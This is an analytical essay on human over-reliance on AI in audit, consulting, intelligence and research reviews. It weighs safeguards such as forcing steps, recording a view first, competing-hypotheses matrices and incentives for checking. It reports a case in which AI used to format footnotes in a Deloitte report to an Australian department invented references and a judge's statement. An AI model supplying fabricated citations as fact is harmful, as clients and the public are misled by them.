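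The experiment at Boston Consulting Group remains better evidence about consultants than any collection of scandals, because it counted right answers as well as wrong ones and could show gains from AI.

### AI tools in audit

Auditors have used data-analysis software for years, and some of it now includes AI. KPMG uses AI to score millions of transactions and flag unusual ones, while Deloitte uses it to review board minutes and contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

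There is a strong case for tools that score every transaction. Suppose a company's books contain a million entries, 100 of which are fraudulent. An auditor who tests 1,000 entries at random will usually find none of the fraudulent ones, since the expected number is

1,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

A tool that flags 1,000 entries and catches 80 of the 100 gives the auditor far more to work with. Of the flagged entries, 920 are harmless, so the auditor may get used to false alarms and wave through half of the real cases. Even then, the audit finds 40. (Auditors do better than random sampling in practice because they look for large or odd entries, so the real advantage would be smaller.)

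However, the tool misses 20 fraudulent entries. The firm's other tests may still find some of these, but the firm may drop those tests because the tool has already checked every entry. To know whether a tool improves audits, the firm has to look at the whole audit, including the work that auditors stopped doing.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the six largest firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that no firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the most popular tools, usually to manage software licences. One firm set targets for use, which could encourage teams to run a tool whether or not it helps, much as brokerages that count published notes encourage analysts to write more of them.

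All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's results with the expected ones. These tests checked whether the software worked but didn't cover what auditors do with the results. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the forms used to approve it, though others said they covered these in training. Some older tools had never gone through formal approval. The firms also accepted that AI brought risks their existing procedures might not cover, such as bias in the data a model had learned from, and were planning changes.

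Firms often try out a new tool on a few audits before introducing it more widely, and some choose lower-risk audits for this, which is a sensible way to limit harm. But a tool that works well on the accounts of a simple private company may do worse on a bank's, so the trial could make it look more reliable than it will be on the audits where errors do the most harm.

The FRC's findings are fairly old, as the firms sent their answers in 2024. They then used generative AI only for chatbots and other productivity aids, and Accountancy Age notes that the review excluded generative AI. The finding about monitoring covered automated tools in general, although the magazine's headline refers only to AI. In 2026 the FRC was still monitoring AI's effect on audit quality, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

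When it published the review, the FRC (2025) said that AI tools had significant potential to improve audits if firms used them responsibly. The guidance it issued at the same time requires auditors to document AI tools on the audit file. Because the firms have not measured the tools' effect on audit quality, neither they nor investors can say whether audits have become better or worse, by how much, or whether auditors use the hours they save on the areas of highest risk.

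### A government department as client and user

The Australian department in the Deloitte case was harmed by AI, but it had also approved its use. After assessing the business case, it agreed that Deloitte could use a language model to help analyse the computer code behind the jobseeker penalties, and it licensed and hosted the software itself. The work was difficult and the stakes were high, because a fault in the code could lead to a penalty that the law did not allow. The report identified defects in the system and difficulty in tracing its rules back to the legislation.

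None of the known errors was in the code analysis. That is mildly encouraging, but the academics who exposed the false references could not inspect the code. The department would have needed specialists to repeat part of the analysis to find out how accurate it was.

The errors came from using AI to format footnotes, which must have seemed too trivial to discuss. Few people would think of it as analysis, and officials had concentrated on approving the technical work. But a tool that completes a citation is supplying facts, and at least one of the errors was substantive. In its review of a system that penalises welfare recipients, Deloitte attributed an invented statement to a judge about what the government must prove before it can claim a debt.

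Officials checked the references only superficially before publication. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an assistant director emailed Deloitte a list of formatting problems. The list included missing page numbers and broken links in 11 footnotes, most of them caused by a stray space in the web address. The assistant director did not ask in the email whether the cited works existed or supported the text. Officials may reasonably have assumed that a firm they were paying for independent assurance had checked this, just as a reviewer in an audit firm assumes that a signed-off procedure was carried out. Deloitte had one day to deal with the department's comments.

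After the journalist's questions, Rishniw demanded a check of every reference. The released papers include a list that marks each one as accurate or in need of review. Many were accurate. The others included several publications that the checker could not find, a Senate report credited to the wrong committee, and newspaper articles with the wrong dates. Because the list covers every reference, it gives a proper error rate, though only for one report.

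The letters do not include an estimate of how much time AI saved on the citations. Formatting 138 footnotes by hand might take a day or two. By comparison, Deloitte lost nearly A$100,000 and had to review the whole report again, and senior officials spent five weeks pursuing corrections to a document they had already paid for.

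## Which safeguards restore care, and what do they cost?

Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI, but broke it. A safeguard that seems sound as written can have no effect in practice, so evaluations should measure how much time it takes and whether people keep using it properly when they are busy, as well as its effect on errors.

Suppose a consultant's AI drafts are wrong 10% of the time and an error costs the client 100 hours. A half-hour safeguard that catches a fifth of the errors is worth

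0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 hours

to the client. If consultants spend the half-hour but pay attention only a quarter of the time, it is worth half an hour, which is no more than it costs.

### Steps that interrupt the user

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts people as they make a decision, to get them to think instead of accepting the first answer. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis this way. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 Americans recruited online.

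Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

| Group | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
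|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI, shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| AI with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps helped people reject bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with a forcing step must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

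If people behaved the same way with other systems, a forcing step would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The step could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might for an auditor looking for fraud. These estimates are rough because the differences behind them are small and may be partly due to chance.

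The steps also take time. Participants took an average of 15 minutes to answer 26 questions and some questionnaires, or about 35 seconds a question, so a 30-second wait is long by comparison. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, and that those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chose its software based on what staff liked could therefore end up with the less safe design.

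Explaining the AI's answer is less disruptive, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations alone don't reduce over-reliance and can increase it by making people trust the system more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which easy-to-understand explanations did reduce it. Both results would make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If an AI wrongly says that sales grew by 12%, a paragraph justifying the figure gives the analyst more to read, while a link to the page of the annual report that says 9% makes the error easy to find. Raees and Papangelis similarly note that people over-rely less when getting the right answer matters much more to them.

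### Questioning the AI's plan

Many AI systems now show users a plan before carrying out a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes in it. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft.

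One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. In the farm trial, for example, an analyst might have noticed that the AI had assumed the board cared more about land than money. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

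People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than those who asked what would happen if a step changed. But none of the three groups differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer looking for assumptions, but little evidence that either approach catches more errors than clicking "Proceed" alone.

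A statistical model in the paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 58% for the what-if group and 52% for those without questions, which reverses the order in the raw results. The model also estimates that people were more accurate on the drafts with errors, while the raw results show they were less accurate.

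A plausible explanation is that Ghosh and colleagues accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in the model. If so, the 33% is an error rate and the assumptions group did best. But the paper calls it accuracy, so this experiment does not give a firm good reason to adopt the assumptions prompt.

The questions did not significantly increase people's reported mental effort, but the researchers did not report how long people took. People rated the combination of both sets of questions as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and also worked without them. Only two said they would rather not have either kind in their everyday tools. The assumptions prompt helped one participant realise that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material.

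### Writing down a view first

An analyst who records an answer before opening the AI's draft can compare the two. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they made up their minds before seeing an AI's recommendation. In their own experiment, though, answering first was not significantly better than waiting 30 seconds for the recommendation or clicking a button to see it.

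People sometimes abandon an answer even after committing to it. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, all participants answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In the farm trial, analysts who had stated a preference gave it up more than half the time when the agent disagreed. People may also err in the other direction, by clinging to a first guess or resisting advice they did not ask for.

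The time this safeguard takes depends on how much the analyst has to write down. Doing the whole analysis first would use up all the time that AI saves. Before a 36-hour project, an analyst could instead spend ten minutes, less than 0.5% of the project's time, noting the likely answer, the probability that it is right and one finding that would change it. None of these experiments tested such a short version.

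The note would help the firm measure the analyst's judgement, even if it did nothing to improve it. Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.40 a share, sees the AI's forecast of $2.20, and publishes $2.35. If the company earns $2.10, the AI helped, but the analyst should have moved further. After a hundred such forecasts, the firm would know whether the analyst usually gives the AI too much weight or too little. This works only if analysts write down their own figure before seeing the AI's. Someone in a hurry might look at the AI's forecast and then invent an "independent" one close to it.

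### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies had remedies for premature conclusions long before AI chat assistants. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer set out in his book for CIA analysts. It is one of many *structured analytic techniques*, or set procedures for working through a problem. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the 2004 US intelligence reforms made such techniques mandatory.

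ACH has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). For a country that has moved tanks to its neighbour's border, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field hospitals have opened | 2 | −1 | −1 |
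| Officers are still going on leave | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| State television is threatening war | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −2 |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that does not help to separate the explanations, in this case the tanks, which fit all three equally well. In the fifth step, the analyst adds up the negative ratings and ignores the positive ones. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely, so the analyst tentatively concludes that the country is bluffing.

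The sixth step is to test how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items. If the source of the report about officers' leave may be lying, the analyst can remove that report. The total for an attack then rises to zero, and an attack becomes the most likely explanation. The analyst reports the conclusions in the seventh step and, in the eighth, lists future signs that would support or undermine them, such as deliveries of ammunition.

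This makes it harder to consider only the favoured explanation, and the sixth step shows the reader how fragile the conclusion is. But ignoring the positive ratings throws away information. ACH also has no place for how common each explanation is to begin with. In the earlier example, field hospitals appeared before 60% of attacks and in 10% of bluffs, which raised the chance of an attack from 50% to 86%. If only 5% of such crises end in an attack, the same hospitals raise the chance to

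(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

and a bluff is still much more likely. The ratings in the matrix would be the same in both cases.

### A trial with 50 intelligence analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of training in ACH and used it on a test case. The others did the same case without ACH and were trained afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, later examined the same analysts' written work.

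The case concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a particular language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. Correctly combined, with the characteristics treated as independent, this information gave a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and a lower chance for each of the other three.

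| | Used ACH | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of how informative the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Tested whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. Their average error was larger, though the difference could be due to chance. They were much better at rating which evidence was useful, but those who rated it best were hardly more accurate in their answers than the rest. The analysts using ACH also used the population shares much less, perhaps because no step in the procedure requires them.

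Most analysts did not follow the technique fully. Five of the 25 counted only the evidence against each tribe, as the instructions required, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that a British defence manual tells analysts to add up how well the evidence fits each explanation, which is a different method from ACH.

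The analysts may have been right to ignore the rule about negative evidence, since it discards useful information. If so, following ACH more strictly might not help them. Other trials provide little more support for ACH. In an experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without analytic experience but not among those with it, who were already less biased.

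The British trial gave the analysts all four possible answers. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH fails on a tidy case, it is unlikely to do better on messy real ones. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but the trial could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. For the Iraq estimate, listing "no weapons" as a possible answer might have helped more than any of the scores.

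Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers took five points off each. These corrections cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to nine.

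These gains look less impressive beside two very simple methods. Giving each tribe a 25% chance would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, which is smaller than the typical analyst's error even after the correction. Ignoring all 12 characteristics and repeating the population shares would have produced an average error of 9.5 points, nearly as good as averaging the estimates of 50 analysts. An agency could therefore gain a lot by asking analysts to start from how common each explanation is and to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Both steps take minutes, though in real cases it may be hard to say how common an explanation is.

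Averaging takes more labour because several people do the same work, but most of the benefit came from the first three analysts. Averaging would help less if they all started from the same AI draft.

### Using AI to argue the other side

An AI system could do some of the tedious work in these techniques, such as listing explanations that a draft does not test, filling in a first version of the matrix, or writing the best case for the opposite conclusion. But this is useful only if the analyst is free to act on what the AI finds. In 2002, the obstacle to a paper arguing that Iraq had disarmed was getting it published, not finding the time to write it.

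When BCG consultants challenged GPT-4, it mostly responded with more arguments for its original answer, so asking a system to review its own advice in the same conversation may not be enough. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict them. If this carries over to analysts, they may do better to ask for a fair selection of the evidence than for the opposite case.

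Suppose an AI reviewer examines 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong. It raises a serious objection to six of the ten wrong drafts and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. A consultant who spends an hour on each objection uses 24 hours and can find up to six errors. Finding all six would save the client 600 hours. Running the four-hour check on every draft would take 400 hours and find five errors.

A reviewer told to always argue the other side would object to all 100 drafts. Its arguments might still be useful, but the fact that it objected wouldn't help the consultant tell which drafts were wrong. After a few weeks, many people would stop reading the objections. Even the first reviewer raises three false alarms for every real error, so a firm would need to record how often consultants investigate the objections and what they find.

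The reviewer should also examine the evidence before it sees the analyst's conclusion, or it may simply agree. Macnamara (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question. If researchers keep adjusting their prompts, the AI's coding of the studies may become less independent of their own.

### Guidance for AI-assisted reviews

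Systematic reviews are a good place to test safeguards, because people can check the data an AI extracts against the original papers. Macnamara discusses a project in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies. A person would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they were extracting.

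Checking everything would use up much of the time the AI saves. At a minute each, 200,000 data points would take more than 3,300 hours to check. But if they covered 200 variables, such as the number of participants or their average age, a reviewer could check 50 randomly chosen entries for each variable in about 167 hours. That would be enough to show which variables the AI handled well and which needed a person. It is a much better use of time than checking every tenth number, because the errors are concentrated in particular variables.

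Analysis Group (2025), a consulting firm, announced a randomised experiment on this kind of work among its own staff. Some employees had only AI tools, while others also had training and guidance for the task. The firm called the initial findings promising. Participants in the pilot said the guidance helped them spend less effort on extracting data and more on reviewing it, and that learning to systematically check the AI's output improved their work.

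*From Tool Access to Workflow Advantage*, Analysis Group's later interview with Timothy DeStefano, an economist working on the experiment, describes what such guidance can contain. The guidance specifies which parts the AI does and which a person must verify, provides templates for the output, and sets out when to run the AI again or ask an expert. Staff cross-check important facts, confirm citations and record recurring mistakes so that the firm can update the instructions.

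These are sensible steps, but neither account gives an error rate or the number of hours saved. People's impressions are a weak substitute, because participants in other experiments badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. BCG consultants who took a short course on prompting GPT-4 did no better than those who didn't, and possibly worse. Unlike that course, Analysis Group's guidance covers how to check the output, so it may well work better. The experiment could show whether it does if the firm publishes both groups' accuracy and time.

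People may also fail to follow the guidance. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes a one-day exercise in which three groups of graduate students did pilot reviews with and without AI. The students did not keep the two phases properly separate, and the paper concludes that doing so takes explicit checkpoints and written records of decisions. *GUEST* (2026) offers preliminary guidelines for using and evaluating AI in these reviews, but the existence of guidelines does not prove that following them reduces errors.

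### When speed is what pays

The safeguard took half an hour and was worth two hours to the client. A consultant who bears a tenth of the loss gains only 12 minutes from that half hour, so they will skip the safeguard, or click through it if it is mandatory. The firm could redesign the safeguard to take less than 12 minutes, or make the consultant bear at least a quarter of the loss.

A reward for publishing first can lead analysts to skip a safeguard even if they bear the whole loss from an error. Suppose a sell-side analyst who skips it publishes half an hour sooner and gains commission worth two hours of pay. Using the safeguard then costs the analyst the equivalent of two and a half hours of pay, more than the two hours of pay it is worth to the client, so the analyst would still skip it. Better training or a cleverer prompt will not change this. The firm has to make the safeguard much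 quicker, pay less for speed or pay more for accuracy.

Scoring forecasts is the most direct way to pay for accuracy. The experiment with payment and immediate feedback suggests that people reject more of an AI's mistakes when they are paid for right answers. A brokerage could pay analysts extra for improving on the AI's forecast, so that copying it would earn them nothing more. This would take very little of the analysts' time, but the brokerage would have to value accuracy enough to pay for it. The investment bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied did not pay its analysts for accuracy.

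Most consultants and many intelligence analysts never get a clear result to score. A firm can pay for their checking instead, but it then has to know whether they did it. Suppose skipping a four-hour check saves a consultant four hours, and a reviewer repeats one check in 20. To discourage skipping, the penalty would have to be worth more than

4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 hours

of the consultant's time, even if the reviewer always notices. Dismissal is far more severe, yet a fifth of the auditors in McNair's survey admitted to premature sign-off. They presumably thought that nobody would find out. Repeating more of the checks may therefore work better than increasing the penalty.

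A firm could also occasionally plant an error in an AI draft and record who finds it. This measures checking directly and gives staff a reason to read drafts from a system that is nearly always right. The firm has to remove the error before the draft reaches a client, and it should tell staff that it uses such tests, or they may feel tricked.

Protected review time helps analysts who want to check their work but have no hours left. A manager could reserve four hours of a project for checking and forbid writing during them. But if the manager counts only finished reports, staff will probably write during those hours anyway, just as auditors under tight budgets hid their overtime.

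The FactSet study gives some support for limiting the number of companies each analyst covers, because accuracy fell mostly among analysts who followed many companies. But the researchers did not assign workloads at random, so a limit might not reproduce the better results of the less busy analysts. A limit would also be expensive. A brokerage that reduced each analyst's coverage from 20 companies to 15 would have to hire a third more analysts or drop a quarter of the companies it covers, probably small ones that few other analysts follow.

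Disclosing AI use takes much less effort but does less to restore care. If analysts disclose only that AI helped with a report, the client can't tell whether anyone checked it, and the disclosure will be even less informative once nearly every report has one. Analysts also may not know what to disclose. In the farm trial, few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A client would learn more from a short list of the decisions the AI made, the alternatives the analyst tried and the checks the analyst completed. For the farm programme, the analyst could report that the agent chose yield per hectare and that yield per dollar gave a result below the board's threshold.

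Such a list can also change what clients pay for, because it lets them compare a careful firm with a careless one. Clients need some way to verify the list, so they could ask for the records of two or three randomly chosen checks and withhold part of the fee until they have seen them. Deloitte's refund shows that a client can make a firm pay for errors, but the firm also has to reward the people who do the checking.

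A common deadline would reduce the reward for being first. If all brokerages agreed to publish their forecasts at eight the next morning, an analyst could spend the evening checking without losing trades to a faster rival. Regulators might object to competitors making such an agreement, and investors who wanted a rough forecast that afternoon would not get one. A common deadline would suit intelligence agencies even less, because some warnings can't wait until morning.
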